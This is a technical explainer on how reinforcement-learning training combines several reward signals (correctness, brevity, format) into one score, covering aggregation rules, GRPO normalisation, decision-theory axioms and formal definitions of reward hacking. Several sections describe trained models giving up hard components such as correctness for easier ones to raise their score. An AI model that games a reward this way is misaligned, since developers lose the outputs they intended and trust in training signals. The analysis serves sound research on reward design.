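# Monotonicity and manipulability failures in composite reward functions

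## How several reward signals become one score

A composite reward function is a formula that combines several measurements of an AI system's output into the single number that reinforcement learning maximises. During this training, the system produces an output, a program or a second model grades it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One grade seldom covers everything the developers want. They may want a maths answer to be correct, readable and reasonably short, so they grade each quality separately and combine the grades. Some of the formulas in use let the total rise when one grade gets worse and the others stay the same. Even with formulas that never do this, training can still produce short, readable answers that are wrong.

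The formulas for combining reward signals, and concerns about them, predate their use in AI. Multi-criteria decision analysis compares options, such as sites for an airport, that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one, and index-number theory studies how to combine many prices into one price level. All three fields have theorems about which formulas give bad results, and much of that work also applies to rewards because the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers measure.

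A policy is a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt a probability; a language model is such a rule. The reward is the number that a response earns. A reward component is one of the separate signals behind that number, oriented so that higher is better (brevity, say, instead of length). Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the combination as a function of the component scores:

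R = f(r₁, …, rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the components, f is the aggregation rule and R is the composite reward. The number of components varies between papers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses three for mathematics (accuracy, format and length). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on a few processors, describes a five-component reward for a search agent. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses up to 17, each a criterion on a rubric, a checklist that a judge model scores item by item.

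In the simplest set-up, the training algorithm receives only R, so it can't use any information that f discards. Yuan and colleagues point out that, with equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer can earn the same reward as a well-formatted wrong one.

### Five rules on one example

Suppose a model gives three responses to one maths problem. A grader gives each response two scores from 0 to 1, one for correctness, with partial credit, and one for brevity. Response A is correct but long, response B is shorter but has a small mistake, and response C is a wrong guess with no working.

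| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum | Gate | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum, the usual choice, multiplies each component by a fixed weight (here 0.5) and adds the results. In this example, it scores a worthless guess only 0.1 below a correct solution.

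Multiplying the component rewards makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that handle images and text, multiplies three rewards labelled judge, think and answer. Using the product instead of the plain average of these rewards raised the model's score on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, from 46.1 to 49.4.

The minimum rule uses the lowest component as the score and ignores the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies it to a slightly different problem, in which several reward models estimate the same quantity and the lowest estimate is the most cautious.

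A gate is a condition that must hold before another component earns credit. In *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), component rₖ counts in full if another component reaches a threshold t, and counts as zero otherwise. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 on correctness and then averages, so C gets no credit for brevity. Verma recommends gating on correctness once a policy has started to exploit a multi-part reward. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* mentions a blunter version, which sets an absolute minimum on each criterion and eliminates the options that miss it before scoring starts.

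The last column is the mean of the components minus a penalty for their spread:

R = mean(r₁, …, rₖ) − β × variance(r₁, …, rₖ)

The table uses β = 2, so A, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.16, scores 0.6 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.28. The ensemble work uses the same formula to penalise responses on which its reward models disagree. Montero and colleagues apply it across different objectives, as an alternative to their main rule, a soft minimum. The soft minimum has a coefficient that makes it the plain mean at zero and the hard minimum at infinity. When the components are close together, it nearly equals the mean minus a variance penalty, but the two rules diverge as the components spread out. Raising a component always raises the soft minimum, but it can lower the score from the explicit penalty formula.

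### Scoring a response against its group

Many of the experiments on composite rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each prompt the current policy generates a group of n responses (64 in their own run), and each response gets a reward R₁, …, Rₙ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for response i:

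Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network to estimate how much reward to expect; in GRPO the group average does that job at a much lower cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their standard deviation is small. The division also removes information about scale. Liu and colleagues give the example of a group of two responses scored on two yes-or-no components. The advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that satisfies both components is reinforced no more strongly than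 a response that satisfies one.

Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each component separately within the group before adding them together, which turns the case of 0 and 2 into −1.4142 and 1.4142. It then rescales the results over the whole training batch. Besides affecting resolution, normalising the components first can change how the responses rank. Normalising the total never does, because it subtracts the same number from every response's total in the group and divides them all by another.

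### Four properties of a rule

A composite is monotone if raising one component, with the others fixed, never lowers it, and strictly monotone if doing so always raises it. The minimum is monotone but not strictly monotone. With brevity at 0.2, improving correctness from 0.6 to 1.0 leaves the composite at 0.2. The spread penalty with β = 2 is not monotone. Response A scores 0.28 with correctness at 1.0, but 0.32 if its correctness drops to 0.8 and its brevity is unchanged.

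Separability means that how two options compare does not depend on the components on which they are equal. The minimum is not separable, as adding a format score to the example shows. If A and B both have perfect format, B wins by 0.6 to 0.2, but if both score 0.1 on format, they tie at 0.1. A weighted sum is separable because the shared term cancels. Morton's *Multiattribute value elicitation* treats a closely related condition from decision analysis, preferential independence, as the basis for scoring options attribute by attribute and, typically, adding up the scores.

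Independence of other options means that adding or removing a third option does not change how two others compare. A weighted sum of raw scores has this property, but it can be lost if the trainer normalises each component within the group before adding. Suppose A and B are in a group with a response D that scores 0.6 on correctness and 0.0 on brevity. If each component is divided by its sample standard deviation and the results are added, A leads B by 0.42. If the bare guess C replaces D, B leads A by 0.21. This rank reversal happens because A leads on correctness by the same raw margin as B leads on brevity, so the component with the smaller spread in the group determines which ranks higher, and the third response determines which component has the smaller spread.

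Compensation means that a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. B scores 0.4 lower than A on correctness and 0.4 higher on brevity, so the equal-weight sum gives them the same composite score. The minimum does not allow this kind of compensation. If B's correctness falls to 0.5, its composite score cannot exceed 0.5, however high its brevity score is.

Whether compensation is a fault depends on the components. Trading a little elegance for a little speed is reasonable. Montero and colleagues use "constraint neglect" to describe a more serious trade, in which high correctness offsets a failure on safety or format. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of averages. Five components at 0.8 have the same mean as four at 1.0 and one at zero, but if the zero is for safety, few people would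 call the two responses equally good. The paper also criticizes averages for giving as much credit for improving an already satisfactory component as for improving a very poor one.

### Hackable pairs

All of these properties concern the formula alone. The harder question is whether raising the composite serves what the developers actually want, which they can rarely write down in full. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the danger. Let J₁(π) be the reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) the reward it can expect under another. The two functions form a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

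J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ rank π and π′ in opposite orders. For a composite reward, J₁ would come from the composite and J₂ from the true goal.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, its reward function and the owner's form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the owner prefers the two rooms. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is safe, at least among policies that definitely clean or definitely skip each room, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that when all policies that may act at random are included, a pair is safe only if the two functions rank all policies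 identically or one of them is constant. This standard is severe for composites, because two weighted sums of the same components with slightly different weights will generally rank some pair of policies in opposite ways.

The definition is met if a bad step exists anywhere, even if training never takes it. Later definitions concern the policy that optimisation produces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the stand-in reward and the true reward correlate. It defines hacking as optimising the stand-in and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the best policy available. Li and colleagues adapt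 the original idea to several rewards. In their version, a composite exhibits multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some policy with a lower composite score.

None of these definitions requires f to be badly behaved.

### Three ways to gain while a component falls

The formula may raise the total score because a component score fell. Under the spread penalty, Response A's total rose by 0.04 when it became less correct and nothing else changed. This is a failure of monotonicity, and anyone can find it by working through the formula by hand before training begins.

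A response's score may instead depend on the other responses in its group. Under component-wise normalisation, B overtook A, the more correct response, because the third response in the group changed. In training, the policy generates the whole group, so the rate at which the score trades correctness for brevity drifts as the policy changes, even when the reward weights stay fixed.

A policy can also raise its score by giving up a harder component for an easier one, even when the formula is monotone and unaffected by the other options. Suppose correctness and brevity each have a weight of 0.5, and a problem is hard enough that the model solves it 30% of the time when it writes out long working, which scores nothing for brevity. A bare guess gets full marks for brevity and, for simplicity, is always wrong. The working then scores 0.15 on average and the guess scores 0.5, so training moves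 the policy towards guessing. A short correct answer would score 1.0, but the model cannot yet produce one reliably. Monotonicity applies only when two responses differ in one component and match in all the rest. The responses a model can produce mostly differ in several components at once, because effort put into one component takes effort away from another.

In most of the training failures that researchers have reported, the model gives up a component that is hard to improve for one that is easier, which is consistent with the monotonicity axioms. Li and colleagues saw correctness collapse when they trained models on a plain sum of correctness and brevity, and again when they used the minimum of the two, which is also monotone. Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall while a fixed weighted sum of three individually sensible components rose. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective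 is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, writing about agents in games and simulators, trace many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudge how small or multiple rewards add up. For example, a racing agent may circle through checkpoints for points and never finish the race.

It is harder to say how often this happens in commercial training. Li and colleagues deliberately planted synthetic second rewards, so their runs show only that the collapse can happen. Their theorem clarifies the formula's role by showing that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training settles on the easier component under any rule that treats the components alike and gives some reward for success on just one. Monotonicity is one of the theorem's assumptions.

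## What the axioms say about each way of combining scores

Many aggregation rules are monotonic, including the sum, the product and the minimum. Separability narrows the choice sharply. If a ranking of responses is separable and continuous, and at least three components matter, the composite must be a sum of the components, each of which may first be transformed in its own way. One more axiom then determines the transformations.

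### Why separability leads to a sum

*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the formal definition. Take any group S of components, and write (x, z) for a response with the scores of x on S and the scores of z on everything else. A ranking is separable if, for every group S and all x, y, z and z′,

(x, z) ≻ (y, z) exactly when (x, z′) ≻ (y, z′)

where ≻ means "ranks above". The scores that two responses share can change from z to z′ without changing their order.

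The additive representation theorem starts from a complete and transitive ranking of responses with three further features. The ranking is separable. It is continuous, so if one response beats another, responses with nearly the same scores do too. And at least three components are essential, meaning that a change in that component alone sometimes changes the ranking. Then there are functions u₁ to uₖ, one for each component, such that the ranking always agrees with

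R = u₁(r₁) + … + uₖ(rₖ)

These functions are unique up to adding constants and multiplying them all by the same positive number. The weighted sum is the case where each uᵢ is a straight line. The product is also such a sum when all scores are positive, because r₁ × r₂ × r₃ gives the same ranking as log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) also states the converse, that every sum of this kind is separable.

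The economist Gérard Debreu proved the theorem around 1960, in a paper later reprinted as Debreu (2013), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, brought this work into applied decision analysis, where separability is called preferential independence.

The proof uses trades between correctness and brevity to measure both on one scale. It starts with a low correctness c₀, a low brevity b₀ and a slightly higher brevity b₁. Some correctness c₁ makes (c₁, b₀) exactly as good as (c₀, b₁), so the step from c₀ to c₁ is worth the same as the step from b₀ to b₁. Trading again gives levels c₂ and b₂ for which (c₂, b₀), (c₁, b₁) and (c₀, b₂) are all equally good. Each of these three responses is two steps up from (c₀, b₀). If the step count is to serve as a score, then (c₂,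 b₁) and (c₁, b₂), both three steps up, must also be equally good, which is the hexagon condition.

With only two components, the condition can fail. It fails for R = c + b + min(c, b), which rises whenever either correctness (c) or brevity (b) rises. Suppose the correctness levels are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the brevity levels are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and a step raises one component by one level, starting from (0, 0.2). Both one-step responses score 0.6, and all three two-step responses score 1.0. Any sum of transformed components that matched these ties would also have to tie the two three-step responses, but R gives (0.6, 0.6) a score of 1.8 and (0.2, 1.0) only 1.4. No such sum can therefore reproduce R's ranking.

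A third component removes the problem. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that the hexagon condition follows from separability when there are three essential components, but is a separate assumption when there are two. Suppose an improvement in format is worth exactly as much as the first step of brevity. Since (c₂, b₀) ties with (c₁, b₁), the correctness step from c₁ to c₂ is worth the same as that brevity step, and so the same as the format improvement. By separability, this holds at every level of brevity. The same reasoning applies to the brevity step from b₁ to b₂. So (c₂, b₁) and (c₁, b₂) tie, because both are exactly as good as (c₁, b₁) with better format. Smaller and smaller steps then fill in the scale, and continuity covers the gaps.

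Debreu's own proof is geometric. We can draw correctness and brevity as the axes of a plane, with curves joining equally good responses. An additive scale exists when the two axes can be stretched so that those curves become parallel straight lines. His proof uses a theorem about when three families of curves can be straightened together in this way. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that the algebraic approach, which includes step-counting, is preferable to the topological one.

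A rubric with 17 criteria has 131,070 groups to check for separability, leaving out the empty group and the full set. But the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are each separable from the rest, so are their union, intersection and differences. It's therefore enough to check 16 overlapping pairs (criteria 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on).

Reasonable preferences can be impossible to express as a sum of transformed components, even when they are monotone. Suppose a developer grades code on tests passed, documentation and speed. One program scores 0.8 on documentation and 0.4 on speed, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If both pass every test, the developer prefers the faster one. If both fail half the tests, the developer prefers the better-documented one, because somebody will have to repair it. A higher score on any component still makes a program better,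 so the preference is monotone. But no sum can express it, because the term for tests passed is the same for both programs and cancels, so the sum must rank them the same way in both cases.

Gorman's theorem does not cover the minimum or the lexicographic order (rank by the most important component and use the next one only to break ties). The minimum is continuous but only weakly separable, meaning that changing a shared score can turn a win into a tie but never into a loss. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which the theorem fails when separability is not strict. The lexicographic order is fully separable but not continuous, because the smallest lead in correctness outweighs any lead in brevity. If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no formula that assigns each response a single number can reproduce the lexicographic ranking. If correctness moves only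 in steps of 0.1, however, 100 × correctness + brevity reproduces it.

### Which sum: adding constants or rescaling

The theorem leaves the functions uᵢ open. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, restate six axioms from social choice theory that nearly determine them. Their problem is to combine the rewards that different people would give to the same output, but the arithmetic carries over to components. The axioms are:

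- strict monotonicity;
- continuity;
- separability, under the name "independence of unconcerned agents";
- symmetry, so that it doesn't matter whose reward is whose;
- the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which evening out two unequal rewards without changing their total does no harm;
- translation independence, under which adding a constant to the rewards leaves the ranking alone.

Symmetry makes all the functions uᵢ the same function u. If adding t to every reward leaves the ranking alone, the sum of the u(rᵢ + t) must rank responses exactly as the sum of the u(rᵢ) does. Since u is unique up to scale and an added constant, u(r + t) has to equal a × u(r) + d, where a and d depend only on t. Among increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this. The result is a family of rules with one parameter α:

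R = (1/α) × log(mean of exp(αrᵢ))

At α = 0 the rule is the plain mean, and with α below zero it is the soft minimum that Montero and colleagues use in training. In the earlier example, α = −2 gives 0.45 for response A (correct but long), 0.60 for B (nearly correct and shorter) and 0.28 for C (a bare wrong guess). Positive values of α favour uneven scores, so with α = +2 the results are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.72, and the guess scores higher than the nearly correct answer.

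Park and colleagues' statement of the result needs two corrections. They allow a different constant to be added for each person, but the exponential rules satisfy the axiom only if the constant is the same for everyone. If the constants could differ, only the plain mean would remain. They also let α take any value, but the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out values above zero.

Scale independence means that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the ranking. If this axiom replaces translation independence, the same argument leads to powers and logarithms, and the rules are power means and, at α = 0, the product. Park and colleagues attribute this version to concurrent work by Zhong and colleagues.

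Adding a constant to every score can change how the product ranks two responses. If one response scores 0.8 and 0.1 and another scores 0.3 and 0.3, the product ranks the second higher, by 0.09 to 0.08. With 1 added to every score, it ranks the first higher, by 1.98 to 1.69. The soft minimum's ranking doesn't change when a constant is added, but it can change when every score is multiplied by one. With α = −1, it ranks scores of 1.0 and 0.4 above 0.6 and 0.6 (0.66 against 0.60), but if the grader marks out of 10 instead of 1, the order reverses (4.7 against 6.0). A developer who changes the marking scale therefore has to change α as well.

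The choice should therefore depend on whether the grader's scores have a real zero. The share of tests passed does, which makes the product sensible. Scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons don't, because training uses only the differences between them, so their product depends on an arbitrary starting point. Park and colleagues mention a remedy from bargaining theory, which is to subtract each reward's lowest possible value before multiplying.

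Symmetry and the Pigou-Dalton principle are much easier to defend when applied to people than to reward components. Few developers think that correctness and brevity are interchangeable, or that a response is better because its scores on the two are closer together with the same total. Dropping symmetry allows separate weights again, but developers then have to explain what those weights mean.

### A weight is an exchange rate

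Most people who set weights ask how important each component is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that in a linear index this is the wrong question. Suppose a country loses one unit on variable j, and ask how much it must gain on variable r to keep the same total. With weights wⱼ and wᵣ the answer is

S = wⱼ / wᵣ

and it is the same wherever the country starts. The ratio of two weights is therefore a price, the amount of one variable that buys a unit of the other, and like any price it depends on the units.

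Munda and Nardo give the example of a sustainability index that includes GDP and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose policymakers will accept a fall of one percentage point in protected species for an extra €100 million of GDP. The weight on species must then be 100 million times the weight on GDP in euros. If the index uses GDP per head instead, the same trade-off in a country of a million people is one point for €100, so the ratio falls to 100 even though the policymakers value species just as much as before.

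Normalising the variables doesn't help. If the index divides each country's figure by the largest one, €100 million of GDP becomes 0.001 (the largest GDP in the example is €100 billion), while €100 of GDP per head becomes about 0.003 (the largest is €32,000). The same judgement still requires weight ratios that differ by a factor of three.

Reward functions have the same problem. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to correctness and brevity, where brevity is 1 − (tokens used / token limit). With a limit of 2,000 tokens, saving 200 tokens raises the reward as much as a 0.1 increase in correctness. With a limit of 4,000, the same saving is equivalent to a 0.05 increase, even though the weights haven't changed.

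The only method Munda and Nardo accept for setting weights in a linear index is to ask directly how much of one component someone would trade for another. Suppose a developer is indifferent between a response with correctness 0.9 and brevity 0.2 and another with correctness 0.8 and brevity 0.7. Then 0.1 of correctness is worth 0.5 of brevity, so correctness needs five times the weight, or 5/6 against 1/6. With k components, k − 1 such judgements and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 fix all the weights. With weights of 5/6 and 1/6, response A scores 0.87, B 0.60 and C 0.17, a more sensible spread than equal weights gave. The method requires scores free of uncertainty, which Munda and Nardo say are rare in practice, and a constant exchange rate. If the developer would give up less correctness for extra brevity when an answer is already short, brevity needs a curved function rather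 than just a weight.

Munda and Nardo also argue that anyone who wants weights to express importance must give up compensation and use a rule based on pairwise majorities. Such a rule compares two options at a time and credits each variable's weight to the option that does better on it. A later article, *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009), develops an index along these lines. These rules ignore how much better an option does on each variable, which is a serious loss of information in training because a policy usually improves in small steps. Asking developers for exchange rates between variables is the easier fix.

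### When the components are only rankings

Comparing responses by pairwise majority can fail to produce a best one. Suppose correctness ranks three responses A, B, C, brevity ranks them B, C, A, and format ranks them C, A, B. Then A ranks above B on two of the three components, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so every response loses to another.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, any rule based only on rankings has a dictator if it meets three conditions. The rule must turn any set of component rankings into one complete, transitive ranking. It must rank A above B whenever every component does, and its order of A and B must depend only on how the components order those two. A dictator is a component such that whenever it ranks A above B, the rule does too, regardless of the other components' rankings. The lexicographic order meets all three conditions,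 and its top component is the dictator.

The theorem applies when a judge model outputs only which response is better on each criterion. It does not apply when the component scores are comparable numbers, because a rule can then use the exchange rates to weigh a large lead on one component against a small deficit on another.

People who supply rankings or scores can also misreport them. Park and colleagues give an example with two answers. One labeller favours the first by 0.6 to 0.4, and all the others favour the second by 0.8 to 0.2. The rule takes the lowest support any labeller gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a single labeller can lower an answer's score by reporting less support for it. With honest reports, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone labeller exaggerates and reports 13/15 for the first answer and 2/15 for the second, the first answer gets 0.6, which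 matches the labeller's true opinion.

Even with honest labellers, the usual way of learning a reward from comparisons can override a preference that everybody shares. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that people choose response a over response b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

and training finds the reward function r that makes the observed choices most likely. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case where r is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that this method, and a broad class of others that minimise a convex loss, can rank b above a when every person ranks a above b. The methods can also contradict a majority ranking that some weighted sum of the features would have matched.

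A simplified version of their construction shows how. As in their proof, three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Three quarters of the labellers rank them in that order and the rest in reverse. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives a weight of about 0.76 to the first feature and none to the second. The example then adds two nearly identical responses, x and y, which labellers compare only with each other. Response x has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.01 more of the second. If the majority's weights are 1 and 2 and the minority's are −2 and 1, everyone prefers x. But the new comparisons barely change the fitted weights, to about 0.72 and 0.07, which still rank y above x. The features of x and y are so close that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, while the comparisons that labellers disagree on involve much larger differences and dominate the fit.

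The result depends on the restricted form of the reward. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work by Noothigattu and colleagues in which the Bradley-Terry model respects unanimity if the reward function can take any form. Real reward models fall between the linear and unrestricted cases, since they compute features with a large network and then take a weighted sum. The theorem fits best when training adjusts only the final weights and leaves the network frozen. It proves that an override can happen but does not estimate how often. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that respects both unanimity and feasible majority rankings, so the failure comes from the fitting method, not from linear rewards themselves.

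### Rewards that add up over time

So far each response has been scored once, but an agent that acts over many steps receives rewards at every step. A policy π's long-run return on component i, Jᵢ(π), is the expected total of that component's rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on J₁ to Jₖ only if a weighted sum of the component rewards can also reproduce it.

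Suppose policy π₁ has returns of 1 and 0 on two components, and π₂ has returns of 0 and 1. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives expected returns of 0.5 and 0.5. If policies are ranked by their minimum expected return across components, π₁ and π₂ both score 0 and the mixture scores 0.5, so the mixture ranks above both. No single reward can produce this ranking, because under a single reward the mixture's expected return is the average of the two policies' returns and can't exceed the better one. The same example works for the product, and it works for the median if we add a third component on which both policies have a return of 0.

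Skalse and Abate show that lexicographic objectives fail too, as do objectives that count how many components reach a threshold. Maximising the second return provided that the first reaches a set level, which is similar to a gate, also fails. The exceptions are cases where the objective reduces to something simpler, for instance when one component is always the lowest or every policy already meets the constraint.

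These results concern the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some ordinary reward makes it optimal. They care about the whole order because training in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

The theorem also allows using the minimum as the reward for a finished response. Training on this reward maximises the average of the minimum, which differs from the minimum of the averages. For example, a model that alternates between correct, long answers scoring (1, 0) and short, wrong ones scoring (0, 1) averages 0.5 on both components, but its reward is always 0. Developers would want this for most uses, since each user sees one answer, not the average.

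Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Pitis (2023) also builds on in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each objective and the aggregate rank gambles by expected value, and that the aggregate is indifferent between two gambles whenever every objective is. It follows that the aggregate value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. Debreu's theorem allowed curved transformations of the components, but Pitis points out that requiring both the objectives and the aggregate to use expected values makes those transformations linear.

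Even the weighted sum breaks down if the objectives discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and its value halves with each day of delay, while work earns 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value. Adding the two totals gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
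| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four. As seen from the first day, work should gain weight relative to play over time because its value decays more slowly, but an agent that resets its weights each day never makes that shift.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. If an aggregate's reward depends only on the current state and action, the aggregate cannot simultaneously handle objectives with arbitrary discount rates, give each objective some influence, satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and produce plans that remain optimal as time passes. A reward that depends on the history avoids the conflict, and Pitis shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough. The problem doesn't arise when the discount rates are equal or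 when a response is scored once at the end. It concerns agents that run for a long time and collect some rewards immediately and others much later.

### Six rules compared

With three components, the median violates separability. Suppose one response scores 0.2 and 0.9 on two components and another scores 0.5 on both. If both responses score 0.1 on the third component, their medians are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher. If both score 1.0, their medians are 0.9 and 0.5, so the first ranks higher. The median also lets a policy abandon a component without lowering its reward. When every response has perfect format, the bare guess C has a median of 1.0, the same as the correct answer A and higher than B's 0.6.

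A gate can reverse the ranking of two responses when it covers some components and not others. Suppose brevity counts only if correctness reaches 0.5, while format always counts. Two responses are equally correct, but the first scores 0.9 on brevity and 0.3 on format, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.6. If their correctness is at least 0.5, the first leads by 1.2 to 0.8, not counting correctness. If it is lower, the second leads by 0.6 to 0.3. A developer may well want this reversal, since brevity in a wrong answer is worth little.

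The table applies to positive fixed weights, non-negative scores and a fixed threshold for the gate. All six rules are monotone, unlike the mean minus a spread penalty. All six also rank two responses the same way whatever else is in the group, provided they use raw scores rather than scores normalised within the group. The last column ignores special cases in which an objective reduces to a simpler one.

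| Rule | Monotone | Separable | Continuous | Ranking survives adding one constant to all scores | Ranking survives rescaling all scores together | One per-step reward can express it for long-run returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Strictly, if no score is zero | Yes, if no score is zero | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimum | Yes, not strictly | Weakly: wins can become ties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
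| Median | Yes, not strictly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic order | Strictly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gate | Yes, not strictly | No | No | No | No | No |

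## Formulas that pay for a worse component

The six rules in the table above never lower the composite when a component improves. Some other formulas do, and simple algebra can show where. The main example is a formula that penalizes uneven scores.

### Subtracting the variance

Under the spread penalty, the composite is the mean m of the k components minus λ times their variance (λ is the β of the earlier example). If component i rises slightly and the others stay the same, the mean rises at a rate of 1/k and the variance changes at a rate of 2(rᵢ − m)/k. The composite therefore changes at a rate of

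(1/k) × [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)]

This is negative once rᵢ exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). From there on, a policy gains by making that component worse.

Suppose a response scores 0 on four components and x on the fifth, with λ = 1. The mean is 0.2x and the variance is 0.16x², so R = 0.2x − 0.16x². R peaks at x = 0.625, where the fifth component is exactly 0.5 above the mean. Lowering x from 1 to 0.625 raises R from 0.04 to 0.0625, even though the response is worse on one component and better on none.

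When scores run from 0 to 1, a component can exceed the mean by at most 1 − 1/k. The formula is therefore monotone as long as λ is at most k/(2(k − 1)), which is 1 for two components and 0.625 for five. If scores run from 0 to 10, these limits are one tenth as large. Some software divides by k − 1 instead of k when it computes a variance, which lowers the limit to 0.5 for any number of components.

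Even with a larger λ, the formula rewards degradation only when a response's component scores are very uneven. In the example at x = 1, raising the fifth component lowers the composite at a rate of 0.12, while raising any of the other four increases it at a rate of 0.28, so a policy gains more by improving its weak components if it can. It benefits from degrading the strong one when it can't improve the weak ones, for instance when a model has learned the required format but still fails at everything else.

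Using the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't solve the problem. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023), a study of financial risk, points out that this version is not monotone in general either. Raising a component lowers the composite once that component is more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.4x, so with λ = 1 the composite is −0.2x, and any progress on the fifth component lowers it. With only two components and λ = 1, the formula equals the minimum.

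Investors have used the variance formula since the 1950s, applying it to an investment's payoffs in different states of the world instead of to components. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example that Maccheroni and colleagues published in 2009. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely states, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The mean minus the variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the formula favours the first, even though it pays less in one state and the same in the others. The threshold in the finance literature is the same, 1/(2λ) above the mean.

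### The Mazziotta-Pareto indices

The Adjusted Mazziotta-Pareto Index (AMPI) combines social indicators, such as health and income, into one score per country. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe how it works. It first rescales each indicator to run from 70 to 130, and then computes

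AMPI = M − S²/M

where M is the mean of a country's indicators and S² is their variance. The same kind of derivation as before shows that the index falls as indicator xᵢ rises once

xᵢ/M > 1.5 + S²/(2M²)

Lowering an indicator therefore raises the index only when the indicator is above a threshold slightly higher than one and a half times the country's mean. On the 70–130 scale, an indicator can be that high only if there are five or more indicators. Suppose a country has ten, nine at 70 and one at 130. The mean is 76 and the variance 324, so the index is 76 − 324/76, or about 71.7. If the best indicator falls to 120, the mean is 75, the variance is 225 and the index rises to 72. The index peaks when that indicator is at about 112.

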